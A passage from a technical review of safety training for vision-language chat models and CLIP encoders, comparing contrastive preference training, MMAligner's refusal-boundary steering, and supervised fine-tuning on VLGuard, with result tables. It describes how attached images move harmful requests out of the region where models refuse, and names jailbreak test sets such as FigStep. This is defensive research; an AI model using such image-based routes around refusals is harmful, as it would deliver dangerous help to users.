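They write that this version removes all the visual pairs and retains "only response preferences", but not whether they dropped the paired examples or kept them as ordinary answer preferences. If they dropped them, the dataset shrank by 38%, from 53,101 to 32,871, and the test changed the amount of data as well as the method. If they kept them, the amount of data stayed the same and the test isolates the effect of CoPO. Only in the second case would the test show that the image loss adds something plain DPO cannot get from the same requests.

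In another test, they kept CoPO but replaced the rejected image with a random 20% or 50% crop of the preferred one. Both versions had a worse balance than the full method. Crops are a poor substitute in safety training because they often leave the right answer unchanged. Half of a riot photograph usually still shows a riot, so a refusal is still correct, but CoPO would train the model to favour that refusal less for the cropped image than for the full one.

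Careful edits also seem to help in hallucination research. Deng and colleagues replaced generated images with edited ones, which resembled the originals much more closely. All five existing training methods they tested improved on both models, by 0.08 to 1.23 points.

### The effect of more data

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2-VL on subsets of the data.

| Training examples | Average safety score | Over-refusal |
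|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.90% | 4.06% |
| 5,000 | 91.35% | 5.01% |
| 10,000 | 93.21% | 7.02% |
| 20,000 | 95.85% | 8.86% |
| 30,000 | 96.73% | 8.46% |
| 50,000 | 96.40% | 7.21% |
| 53,101 (all) | 96.89% | 6.26% |

Up to 20,000 examples, the model becomes safer but also refuses more harmless requests. After that, safety rises by only about one point, while over-refusal falls from 8.86% to 6.26%. The model may first learn to refuse more often, then need many more examples to learn when a refusal is unnecessary. If so, a team that watched only the safety score might stop too early.

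In the last step in the table, adding about 3,100 examples to 50,000 reduced over-refusal by almost a full point. That is more than a 6% increase in data would normally achieve, so some of the variation is probably noise. The overall fall of 2.6 points is less likely to be noise, and it affects how to interpret the test without visual pairs. If that test left only 32,871 examples, the smaller dataset alone could have raised over-refusal by about two points, since the model trained on 30,000 examples with the full method still refused 8.46% of harmless requests.

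## Separating harmful from harmless inputs in a chat model's hidden states

Preference training rewards the right answer but does not constrain how the model arrives at it. Other methods act directly on the hidden states, the vectors that each of the model's layers computes for every token of the image and text. The last token's state matters most for refusal, because the model uses it to compute the first word of its answer.

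Most chat models are built on a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful text. When a user adds an image to a harmful request, the hidden state moves, and the model often no longer refuses. If the ability to refuse is intact, developers only have to move the state back, which should take far less data than teaching refusal again.

### How an image shifts the hidden state

In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 20,531 images of things such as blood, guns and knives, and had a model caption each one. They asked chat models to describe the toxic content of either the caption or the image. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a toxic answer for 86.9% of the gun captions but only 5.7% of the gun images. Its underlying language model scored 86.4% on the captions, so adding vision had not erased the safety behavior it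 had learned from text. The test is a little odd, though, because describing a picture of a knife does little harm.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, used requests that a model clearly should refuse. They took 972 from the test set MM-SafetyBench, each in a text-only version and a version with an image. They also measured where the hidden states lay relative to a "refusal boundary", which they located in two steps:

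1. They averaged the last token's state over harmless text prompts, and again over harmful text prompts that the model had refused. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a refusal direction $\hat d$.
2. They took 20 harmless inputs and pushed each one's state along $\hat d$ until the model refused. The median push is the boundary $\tau$. Inputs with images have their own boundary, found in the same way.

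| Model | Refused, text only | Refused, with image | Inside boundary, text only | Inside boundary, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.6% | 0.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 49.8% | 91.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 89.0% | 51.9% |

The two measures fall together, which supports the idea that the image moves harmful requests out of the region where the model refuses. But the wording also changes in the examples with images, where the text asks for steps to perform "this activity", which only the image identifies. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) object to such data in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* because the rewording alone might explain the lower refusal rate.

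MMAligner addresses a version of this objection. Two models judged whether the paired versions had the same intent, and each classified at least 97% of the pairs as matching. However, the printed instructions include only the text half of the image version, so this high agreement is hard to interpret. A second check is more convincing. When the models being tested did not refuse a harmful request, 83% to 98% of their responses at least partly addressed the original request, so they had mostly understood it.

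A cleaner experiment leaves the wording alone. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to 655 harmful and 1,319 harmless requests that never mention an image. They tested 17 models, some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. With $H$ as the share of harmful requests refused and $F$ as the share of harmless ones refused, they calculated

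$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(F)\right), \qquad d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A lower threshold $c$ means more refusals overall, and a higher separation $d'$ means that refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests better.

For Qwen3-VL-2B, the blank image raised refusals of harmful requests from 90.1% to 96.8%, and refusals of harmless ones from 40.0% to 74.1%. The threshold fell from −0.52 to −1.25, meaning the model refused more readily. The separation fell from 1.53 to 1.19, meaning it distinguished harmful from harmless requests slightly less well.

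The threshold moved clearly in 17 settings, towards more refusal in 10 and less in 7. Images therefore shift refusal, but the common claim that they weaken it holds for only some models. One is a version of LLaVA-1.5, whose refusals of harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3%.

The same study shows that the hidden state is part of the cause. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang, Feng and colleagues measured the average change that the blank image made to the last token's hidden state, then added this change to the hidden states of 100 harmless requests without an image. Refusals rose from 44 to 65, but did not rise when they added a random change of the same size.

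### Moving harmful inputs across the boundary

MMAligner trains the model to put harmful requests with images back inside the refusal boundary. It uses 200 of the MM-SafetyBench pairs and learns low-rank corrections to the weights, as Safe-CLIP does. The losses are computed at the single layer where harmless text prompts and refused harmful ones are least similar, which is layer 23 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5.

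Let $\tilde e(x)$ be the last token's current state at that layer for an input $x$ with an image, and let $\mu$ be the average state of harmless inputs with images. The signed distance past the boundary is

$$\delta(x) = (\tilde e(x) - \mu) \cdot \hat d - \tau$$

A harmful input with a negative $\delta$ is still outside. For harmful inputs, the loss is

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = 0.5 \log\left(1 + e^{-\delta}\right) + 0.05 \max(0, \delta)^2$$

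averaged over the batch. The first term pulls the input inside, and the second stops it from going too far, which could make the model's output incoherent. An input 6 units outside the boundary has a loss of 3.00. The loss falls to 0.35 at the boundary and 0.20 at 1.2 units inside, then rises to 0.47 at 3 units inside. Training therefore aims for a point just past the boundary.

For harmless inputs, the loss penalises any change from the original state $e(x)$:

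$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \lVert \tilde e(x) - e(x) \rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde\mu_B - \mu_B \rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde\sigma_B - \sigma_B \rVert^2$$

where $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are the mean and variance of the states in the batch, and the tilde marks their current values. Training alternates between a harmful batch and a harmless one.

This is not strictly a contrastive loss, because it has no positives or negatives and never compares a harmful example with a harmless one. The difference between the two groups only supplies the direction $\hat d$. As a result, MMAligner does not correct existing over-refusal. If the original model wrongly refuses a harmless request, the second loss keeps the request's hidden state where it was.

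### Results against fine-tuning

The MMAligner paper compares its method with several kinds of fine-tuning on the same four models. The table shows averages across the models. "Harmless" is the share of responses that the classifier Llama Guard judged harmless. The jailbreak prompts come from JailBreakV.

| Training | Refused, MM-SafetyBench | Harmless, MM-SafetyBench | Refused, VLGuard | Refused, jailbreaks |
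|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 77.4% | 36.2% | 43.0% |
| SFT on the same 200 examples | 67.3% | 88.7% | 53.7% | 52.7% |
| Connecting network only | 70.8% | 88.7% | 83.5% | 71.7% |
| DREAM (SFT, then DPO) | 91.9% | 94.6% | 96.1% | 87.2% |
| Refusals added to benign data | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| MMAligner | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |

Adding refusals to benign data made the models about as safe as MMAligner did, but much less useful, because they refused many ordinary requests. MMAligner lowered the average score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, by about 1.1%, compared with about 10% for training the connecting network alone. Its refusal rate on harmless requests stayed below 4%.

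After the team fine-tuned the models on 1,000 ordinary prompts, the model trained with MMAligner still refused 83% of the harmful MM-SafetyBench requests, compared with 44% for the model trained with SFT. This is a practical advantage because companies often adapt a released model to their own data.

The comparison with fine-tuning is less even than it looks in the table. Two hundred examples are few for SFT, since VLGuard's own training set is about 15 times as large. DREAM's developers did not release their code, so the team used a simplified version of DREAM.

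The refusal rates also need careful interpretation because the judge's instructions count a caution or a bare description of the image as a refusal. For example, after MMAligner's training, LLaVA-NeXT responded to a request about installing hidden cameras by describing the camera in the picture. That response is harmless, but it doesn't show that the model recognised the request as dangerous.

The baseline rates are also inconsistent. Untrained LLaVA-1.5 refused 0.6% of the 972 requests (six) in the first analysis, but 25.4% of the 772 test requests (about 196) taken from the same set. The choice of test requests cannot explain this difference, so the scoring or the setup probably changed.

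The results also seem sensitive to the loss weights. Halving the weight that pulls inputs inside lowered the average refusal rate from 99.8% to 87.5%. Halving the weight that limits the movement lowered the MMBench score from 70.7 to 63.8, but removing that limit lowered it only to 68.4. This unexpected result suggests that scores vary a good deal between training runs.

### Strictly contrastive losses

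The clearest examples of contrastive losses on hidden states come from text-only language models. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) uses a triplet loss, which compares an item with one positive and one negative. In its usual form, with a distance $D$ and a margin $m$, the loss is

$$L = \max(0,\; D(h, h^+) - D(h, h^-) + m)$$

For a harmful prompt, $h$ is the new hidden state, the negative $h^-$ is the state in the original model, and the positive $h^+$ is the target that $h$ should move towards. Suppose the new state is 1 unit from the original and 4 from the target. With a margin of 2, the loss is 5. If training reverses the two distances, the loss falls to 0. A second triplet loss keeps the hidden states of harmless prompts near their original states and away from those of harmful prompts.

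*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) applies a contrastive loss to the last token's state in the final layer. The loss separates harmful requests from harmless ones that the model wrongly refuses, so it targets the errors that MMAligner leaves in place. It pulls states of the same class together and pushes the two classes apart, with more weight on pairs that are still far from where they should be. Neither formula depends on the input being text, so developers would mainly need suitable examples to extend them to images.

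*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* uses the word "contrastive" in describing safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT), a method for multimodal chat models. SRT freezes the whole model and trains one vector $v$, which it adds to the hidden states at one layer. The vector starts as $v_0$, the average difference between the hidden states for harmful text requests that the model refuses and those for risky image-text requests that it wrongly answers. SRT uses the layer where adding $v_0$ raises the tendency to refuse much more for risky inputs than for harmless ones.

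Training then refines the vector. If $E(x; v)$ is the relative change that $v$ causes in a later layer's state, the main loss is

$$L = \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{risky}}\left[\max(0,\; E(x; v_0) - E(x; v))\right] + \lambda_2\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\left[E(x; v)\right]$$

The first term keeps the vector's effect on risky inputs at least as large as it was at the start, and the second shrinks its effect on harmless inputs. Two similar terms act on the model's output. The researchers call the risky set positive and the harmless set negative. However, the loss averages over each set separately and never compares two examples, so SRT, like MMAligner, is contrastive only in the loose sense.

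*Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) puts the contrast in the training data. It trains small additions to a model's input on harmful images paired with requests the model should refuse, and on harmless images paired with similarly worded requests. Without the harmless examples, the additions could learn to trigger refusal from the wording alone.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also separate harmful from harmless inputs in the hidden states, without a loss applied to those states. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used SFT to train models to refuse harmful requests to locate things in images. On a scale from typical harmless requests to typical refused ones, the hidden states for harmful requests to VisionReasoner moved from 0.08 to 0.49, while those for harmless requests moved from 0.04 to 0.11. A loss on hidden states may therefore only reduce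 the data needed for a separation that SFT can also produce.

### Testing whether refusal is intact

MMAligner assumes that the model can still refuse and that the image only keeps the refusal from triggering. To test this, MMAligner shifted the hidden states of 50 harmless inputs with images along the refusal direction by the distance $\tau$. The four models then refused 68% to 92% of the inputs. They refused 0% to 8% after the same shift in the opposite direction, and 0% to 18% after a shift at right angles to the refusal direction.

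This is good evidence that the later layers still produce a refusal when they receive a hidden state that should trigger one. But the researchers shifted the hidden state themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether the earlier layers recognise danger in an image.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the model recognises harm when explicitly harmful text is paired with an image. They found three separate groups of hidden states: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. The gap between refused and answered requests is unsurprising, since the last token's state determines how the answer begins. The answered harmful requests were also far from the harmless ones, which is more informative. Many of the harmful answers also contained safety warnings. On this account, the model recognises the harm but enters a distinct state in which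 it doesn't refuse.

Both accounts support the premise for requests whose harm is stated in text. However, the MMAligner team acknowledge that refusal can't be reactivated for kinds of harm the language model never learned to refuse, which may include some sexual images.

### Harm that arises only from the combination

The runner at the cliff edge is a harder case because the question and the photograph are each harmless on their own. A language model might well object to "How do I practise running along a cliff edge?", but the chat model first has to infer that request from the question and the photograph together.

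Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, studied where models fail to separate safe from unsafe image-text pairs. They made 60 pairs of images that differ only in one small region, such as the colour of a traffic light, and gave both images the same request, such as "Can I cross now?" They asked three models whether each combination of image and request was safe, and separately asked about the detail that differed, such as whether the light was red. The models judged an unsafe combination safe in 78 cases, and in 61 of these they answered the question about the detail correctly.

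To trace the failure, the researchers compared hidden states at each position. In correctly judged cases, information about the hazard passes from the image region to the text after it, and then to the last token. When a model detected a hazard but failed to identify its significance, the hidden states of the text after the image shifted only 9% to 20% as far as in correctly judged cases. When the researchers asked the model about the hazardous detail itself, they shifted 75% to 85% as far. In the misjudged cases, most of the hazard's effect had therefore disappeared before the last token, where MMAligner measures its loss.

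Strengthening the text's attention to the most relevant parts of the image recovered 32 of 59 such hazards. Pushing the last token's state towards "unsafe", which is closer to what MMAligner does, recovered at most 18. These were yes-or-no safety judgements, so the results may not apply exactly to refusals in conversation.

Another of their experiments suggests that the shift caused by images is not the main problem here. It used 57 pairs of requests that share an image and differ by one word, such as standing "behind" or "beyond" a railing at a cliff. The three models judged 43, 39 and 28 pairs correctly with the image, and 42, 38 and 24 with a written caption instead. If the image had been blocking a refusal that works for text, replacing it with a caption should have raised these scores.

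MMAligner might still improve such cases, because its training can change how earlier layers pass information to the last token. On SaLAD, a test set of everyday scenes where only the image shows the danger, it raised the average refusal rate from 24% to 75%. But these rates measure only refusals, which could also rise if the model became more cautious about images in general. To separate ContraSafe-VL's visual contrast pairs, MMAligner would have to move the riot across the boundary without also moving the street festival across it.

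## Comparison with supervised safety fine-tuning

Supervised safety fine-tuning (SFT) trains a chat model to reproduce good answers. It is simple and does well on most safety tests. The argument for using contrast instead has three premises:

1. SFT teaches a model to refuse on the basis of surface cues, such as the wording of a question.
2. Matched safe and unsafe examples remove those cues, because a feature that both examples share cannot predict which one to refuse.
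3. A model trained without the cues therefore becomes safer and refuses fewer harmless requests.

There is good evidence that models trained with SFT rely on surface cues, but much less evidence that contrastive training improves safety with less over-refusal than SFT.

### Results with VLGuard

Training a language model further on images to build a vision-language chat model can damage the safety it already had. Zong and colleagues measured the damage with XSTest, a set of 200 harmful text questions and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Vicuna-7B, the language model inside LLaVA-v1.5-7B, answered 9.5% of the harmful questions, while LLaVA answered 26.5%. A classifier found 247 harmful examples in LLaVA's training data, but retraining without them lowered the rate only to 22.5%.

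The team then fine-tuned three chat models on VLGuard's roughly 3,000 question-answer pairs, mixed with 5,000 ordinary examples from each model's original training data. The table shows how often the models answered each kind of request before and after fine-tuning.

| Requests | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | LLaVA-v1.5-13B | MiniGPT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question about a safe image | 87.5% → 0.9% | 80.7% → 1.3% | 88.2% → 5.2% |
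| Harmful image | 72.6% → 0.2% | 55.9% → 0.0% | 87.3% → 12.4% |
| FigStep (harmful text inside an image) | 90.4% → 0.0% | 92.9% → 0.0% | 93.6% → 2.0% |
| Harmless XSTest question | 91.2% → 80.8% | 85.2% → 77.2% | 88.8% → 81.2% |

These are large improvements for so little data. Three people also compared LLaVA-7B's answers from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. They preferred the new answer for 93% of the harmful questions about safe images and 97% of the harmful images. On harmless requests they preferred it 55% of the time, so the training did not make ordinary answers noticeably worse. The sample was small, with 30 requests of each kind.

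The last row of the table shows that over-refusal increased after SFT, with the share of harmless questions LLaVA-7B answered falling by about ten percentage points. But Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, had answered only 74.0% of them, so the fine-tuned LLaVA was still less prone to over-refusal than Vicuna. Some of the increase is a partial return to Vicuna's original refusal rate.

The ordinary examples are needed to keep the model answering harmless questions. When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B on VLGuard alone, it answered only 41.6% of the harmless XSTest questions. Adding 5,000 text-only examples from the Alpaca dataset raised this to 81.1%, and worked as well as adding LLaVA's own data.

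For newer models, the choice of ordinary data may matter more. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025), InternVL2-8B became overly defensive and noticeably less helpful after fine-tuning on VLGuard and 5,000 examples from LLaVA's training data. LLaVA-7B kept its helpfulness, which the paper attributes to the match between the LLaVA examples and the model's original training data. Wang and colleagues saw a similar drop in a version of LLaVA-NeXT whose training data are not public. Its accuracy on VizWizQA, a test of questions about everyday photographs, fell from 65.0% to 53.2% after SFT on VLGuard and older LLaVA data.

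### Evidence for surface cues

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) traced both missed refusals and over-refusal after SFT to superficial wording features that happened to accompany refusals in the training data.

A chat model may also learn to answer whenever there is an image, because nearly all the image examples used to build it show the model answering. Zong and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they replaced VLGuard with a text-only safety dataset, LLaVA-7B stopped answering a set of harmful text instructions, but it still answered 85.1% of VLGuard's harmful questions about safe images and 87.0% of the FigStep requests.

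Wang and colleagues tested this idea by leaving harmful content out of the training data. They took 2,000 harmless conversations about medical images and replaced one answer in each with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". They mixed these with 5,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned four chat models. The table compares their results for LLaVA-7B with several versions of VLGuard training. For the two sets of attacks, it shows the share that succeeded.

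| Training data | MM-SafetyBench attacks | FigStep attacks | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 96.4% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 75.5% |
| VLGuard and ordinary data | 0.18% | 0.0% | 77.2% | 96.5% |
| The same, without VLGuard's safe questions | 0.18% | 0.0% | 76.8% | 96.0% |
| The same, with one standard refusal sentence | 0.12% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 99.0% |
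| VLGuard alone | 0.05% | 0.0% | 52.0% | 99.0% |
| Refusals on medical images and ordinary data | 5.6% | 0.2% | 90.4% | 82.0% |

Training LLaVA to refuse harmless medical questions made it almost as resistant to these attacks as VLGuard did, with much less over-refusal on XSTest. The other three models gave similar results, with attack success rates below 4%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model could already distinguish harmful requests and only had to learn to refuse them when an image was present. They point out that refusals made up 28.6% of the training data. If the model had simply learned to refuse that often, about 70% of attacks would still have succeeded, and its accuracy on ordinary image questions would have dropped by 15% to 20%. Instead, nearly all attacks failed, and accuracy on VizWizQA stayed at about 55%.

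This rules out random refusal, but not refusal based on the form or topic of a request. The attacks have a recognisable form, with a phrase printed in or under an image and an instruction that refers to it. In one of the paper's examples, the phrase is "persistent headache and fever", and the user asks what is causing these symptoms. The fine-tuned LLaVA refuses. This refusal is counted as a successful defence, but many people would call it over-refusal, and a model that had simply learned to refuse medical questions might well do the same.

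Other results in the paper also suggest the model learned some surface cues. It answered only 88.4% of ordinary requests from MMInstruct, a collection of instructions about images, compared with 99.0% after VLGuard training. Wang and colleagues suspect the model learned to refuse requests like these because the medical data contained many requests to describe an image. When they attached refusals to examples from LLaVA's own training data instead, more attacks succeeded and accuracy on the science test ScienceQA fell by around 15%. Medical images look different from everyday photographs, which may have helped the model avoid refusing ordinary questions. In the MMAligner comparison, too, models trained on benign data with added refusals refused many ordinary requests.

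The content of the safety data also matters more than it appears from the table. Wang and colleagues tried adding medical refusals to LLaVA's full training data, where they made up a much smaller share. At 5%, or more than 30,000 examples, 60.1% of the MM-SafetyBench attacks and 99.8% of the FigStep attacks still succeeded. When Zong and colleagues mixed VLGuard into the same data at only 0.3%, no FigStep attacks succeeded. Examples of real harm therefore seem far more efficient when refusals are rare. Refusals that don't involve real harm may work only when they are common enough to make the model more likely to refuse unusual inputs in general.

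### How much pairing contributes

When Wang and colleagues removed the harmless half of VLGuard's question pairs from the training data, the attack success rate for LLaVA-7B stayed at 0.18%. The largest change among the four models they trained this way was an increase from 0.12% to 2.8%.

The training data always included the 5,000 ordinary examples, which also contain questions the model should answer, so they might have made up for removing the harmless VLGuard questions. A clearer test would remove the harmless questions from a training set that has no ordinary examples. When trained on VLGuard alone, LLaVA-7B answered only 52.0% of the harmless XSTest questions, so VLGuard's harmless questions are not enough to prevent over-refusal.

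The scoring also limits what this experiment can show, because it checks for standard refusal phrases. A model that apologises and then helps with the request counts as safe, while a careful answer without such a phrase counts as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can exaggerate attack success. Attack success was also already at 0.18%, so the harmless questions could hardly lower it.

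The two methods could still differ in over-refusal, but XSTest contains only text, so it cannot measure refusals caused by images. The team also tested the final medical-image version on ordinary conversations about images, but these do not include harmless requests with disturbing or suspicious pictures. A model could pass all these tests and still refuse to help with an article against domestic violence because of the accompanying photograph.

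Most importantly, VLGuard contrasts questions rather than images, so the experiment doesn't test the kind of contrast in ContraSafe-VL's pairs, where a model can't infer the right answer from the wording of the question.

Even ContraSafe-VL does not remove wording as a cue from the whole dataset, because 32,871 of its 53,101 examples are unpaired. In the worst case, a model that ignored the images could label every unpaired example correctly from its wording, plus half of the 20,230 paired examples. That would be 42,986 correct labels, or 81%. The true figure is probably lower, but a model could learn a good deal from the wording before it needed the images.

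Plain SFT on paired data also penalises a model for ignoring the image, and the size of the penalty is easy to calculate. Suppose SFT includes the event-planning question twice, with a refusal as the target for the riot and a plan as the target for the street festival. A model that ignores the image must give the refusal the same probability $p$ both times. If it gives the plan the remaining probability, its average loss on the choice between them is

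$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p) \geq \log 2 = 0.693$$

A model that uses the image and gives the right choice a probability of 0.95 has a loss of only 0.051.

Most of the SFT loss comes from the wording of the answer. If an answer has 100 tokens and an average loss of 0.5 per token, its total loss is 50, and using the image to choose between refusing and helping can reduce that by less than 0.7. CoPO, the image loss used with ContraSafe-VL, compares the same answer under two images, so anything that depends only on the wording cancels out. This might help a model learn more from a limited number of pairs, but the calculation does not prove it, because SFT still gives the model a strong signal at the first word of the answer, where it starts to refuse or help.

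### Encoders trained only on safe data

Encoder models don't generate answers, so they can't learn to refuse through SFT. The simplest alternative is to fine-tune them on safe image-text pairs and hope that unsafe associations fade. Yousaf and colleagues trained a version of CLIP this way, using only Safe-CLIP's preservation losses and no unsafe examples.

| Measure | CLIP | Safe data only | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP |
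|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful images generated, I2P prompts | 37.1% | 34.4% | 16.1% | 16.0% |
| Harmful images generated, ViSU prompts | 23.9% | 20.2% | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| Unsafe descriptions by LLaVA, NudeNet images | 75.5% | 66.8% | 31.5% | 25.4% |
| Unsafe descriptions by LLaVA, SMID images | 24.2% | 17.0% | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| Zero-shot accuracy | 74.3% | 67.3% | 52.2% | 60.2% |

Training on safe data alone does little to reduce harm in image generation, achieving only 13% of Safe-CLIP's reduction on I2P. It also does little for search. With unsafe captions as queries and real nude photographs among the candidates, it lowered the share of unsafe results from 99.6% to 97.0%, while Safe-CLIP lowered it to 43.1%. Most of Safe-CLIP's improvement therefore comes from training on unsafe examples.

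Results on SMID are a partial exception, since training on safe data alone achieved almost half of Safe-CLIP's reduction in unsafe descriptions of these images. The encoder may simply have become worse at representing unusual scenes, so LLaVA described them more blandly.

Poppi and colleagues ran an earlier version of this control and found a similar result. After CLIP was fine-tuned on safe data alone, unsafe ViSU captions retrieved their paired safe image first 1.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the original CLIP and 8.0% for Safe-CLIP. The safe image appeared among the first ten results 30.4% of the time, up from 24.8% with the original CLIP. The encoder had become better at finding the right scene but still tended to rank the unsafe version of it higher.

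If the effects of fine-tuning and redirection simply add up, fine-tuning itself accounts for about a third of the drop in zero-shot accuracy attributed to Safe-CLIP's safety training, and half of the drop for SafeR-CLIP. On the flowers dataset, fine-tuning on safe data alone lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 60.5%, a drop half as large as Safe-CLIP's.

The encoder probably became worse at telling flowers apart because it specialised in everyday scenes. All the safe pairs come from COCO, which shows such scenes, and training raised the share of ViSU's safe captions that the encoder matched to the correct image from 36.8% to 54.5%. More varied safe data might prevent some of the damage without any change to the safety losses.

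Safe-only training is an imperfect substitute for SFT because SFT for chat models includes harmful requests. Safe-CLIP's same-modality redirection is closer to SFT because it gives each unsafe item a fixed target, much as SFT gives each harmful request a target answer. ShieldCLIP failed when Poppi and colleagues trained it with only losses of this kind. Contrastive losses therefore have a clear advantage in encoders, but the advantage comes from their negatives keeping embeddings apart rather than from removing surface cues.

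### SFT followed by visual contrast

ContraSafe-VL is the best source on the effect of image contrast in chat models, because Wu and colleagues report results before and after the contrastive stage. The SFT stage trained the models on the highest-scoring answer to each request. The table compares the models' average safety scores before any of this training, after SFT, and after the later preference training.

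| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.49 | 80.84 | 92.03 |
| SFT | 87.14 | 88.98 | 90.52 |
| SFT, then the best other preference dataset | 95.46 | 96.14 | 95.27 |
| SFT, then ContraSafe-VL with CoPO | 96.89 | 96.93 | 96.35 |

SFT helped the two models with the most room for improvement. Nearly half of Qwen2-VL's gain came from one benchmark, Hades, where its score rose from 33.20 to 93.87. Its score rose only from 80.05 to 82.78 on VLSBench, where the text does not reveal the danger, and fell from 72.50 to 54.29 on the jailbreak test, JailBreakV.

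Qwen3-VL became slightly less safe after SFT. Its VLSBench score fell from 95.27 to 89.78, and its average on three tests of general ability fell from 66.27 to 64.57. One possible reason is that SFT trains a model to imitate its target answers even when its own answers are better. Qwen3-VL was already a strong model, and the targets came from a mix of nine models. Preference training only has to teach the model which of two answers is better, and after it the general ability average rose to 65.72.

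Most of the full method's large improvement over SFT in this table doesn't depend on visual contrast. On Qwen2-VL, the full method adds 9.75 points to the SFT score, and the best other dataset adds 8.32 without any contrast between images. The other datasets achieve 85% of the full method's gain on Qwen2-VL, 90% on InternVL3.5 and 81% on Qwen3-VL. On VLSBench, they achieve about 70% on each model, so ContraSafe-VL accounts for a larger share of the gain on the kind of request it was built for, though its data and its loss could both be responsible.

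The comparison with SFT is uneven in other ways too. The contrastive stage starts from the SFT model, keeps a small SFT term in its loss, and uses all 53,101 examples instead of 20,000. The SFT stage also gave the model few complete pairs from which to learn the contrast between safe and unsafe examples. A random sample of 20,000 would include both halves of a pair only about 14% of the time, or roughly 1,400 of the 10,115 pairs.

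The contrastive stage reduces over-refusal compared with the other preference datasets, but probably not compared with SFT. Qwen2-VL refused 4.06% of harmless requests after only 1,000 preference examples, when it should still have been close to the SFT model, and 6.26% after the full training. Harmful answers fell by three quarters over the same period, which is worth the extra refusals for most products, but under the third premise, both should have improved.

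A fair comparison would train the same untrained model with each method, using the same number of examples. The first version would use SFT on pairs, and the second would use SFT on examples with only one image per question. The third would use DPO on the pairs, with each image's correct answer serving as the rejected answer for the other image, and the fourth would add CoPO to this. Comparing the two SFT versions would measure the effect of paired data, and comparing the two preference versions would measure the effect of CoPO's image loss. The S-VCO experiments on hallucination came close to the second comparison, and paired data accounted for more than half of the improvement in them.

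### Data, computing power and ease of use

The methods also differ in how much work they require from a developer.

| Method | Training examples | Training | Practical requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on VLGuard | About 3,000, plus 5,000 ordinary ones | Under an hour on two A100 GPUs for LLaVA-7B | Ordinary data that suit the model |
| Refusals on medical images | 2,000, plus 5,000 ordinary ones | About two hours on four or eight GPUs, with low-rank adaptation | No harmful data, but a check for new over-refusal |
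| ContraSafe-VL | 20,000 for SFT, then 53,101 preferences | One pass for each stage, updating all weights | Edited image pairs and a frozen copy of the model |
| MMAligner | 200 harmful requests in two versions, plus harmless inputs | Low-rank adaptation, with a loss at one layer | Access to hidden states and a model that can already refuse |
| Safe-CLIP | 165,000 quadruplets | Low-rank adaptation, in batches of 128 | Unsafe images, which the developer must generate |
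| SafeR-CLIP | The ViSU quadruplets, with new safe targets | Nine passes on A6000 GPUs, with low-rank adaptation | The same images, plus a search for the nearest safe captions |
| ShieldCLIP | 179,000 labelled quadruplets | Up to 50 passes on eight A100 GPUs, with low-rank adaptation | Separate safety labels for captions and images |
| HySAC | 165,000 quadruplets | Low-rank adaptation | Changes to any image generator that uses it |

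SFT is the easiest method for a chat model. It needs no frozen copy or matched images, and the model processes only one answer per training example. DPO requires the model to process two answers, and for paired examples CoPO also requires it to process the chosen answer again with the other image. The frozen copy has to make the same calculations, but a developer can run them in advance and store the results.

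Making the data is probably a bigger obstacle than training on them. Zong and colleagues limited even VLGuard to 2,000 training images because of the cost of GPT-4V, which wrote the questions and answers. For ContraSafe-VL, Wu and colleagues had to collect about 478,000 answers. They also used a 235-billion-parameter model to write questions and plan the image edits, and a 397-billion-parameter model to help judge the results. Developers who download the finished dataset avoid this work, but anyone who wants pairs for a new kind of harm has to repeat some of it.

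The encoder methods need far more examples than SFT, but one encoder retrained with Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP or ShieldCLIP can be used in several products. SFT has to be repeated for every chat model, and it doesn't help with search engines that only retrieve results.

Wu and colleagues begin with SFT before contrastive training, so a developer of a chat model can start there, test the model on pairs of images that share a question, and add the contrastive stage only if the model still gets too many of those pairs wrong.

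## How safety and usefulness are measured, and why papers disagree

Researchers test these models with several measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Published results for the same model on the same measure also differ, in one case by a factor of more than six.

### What each score counts

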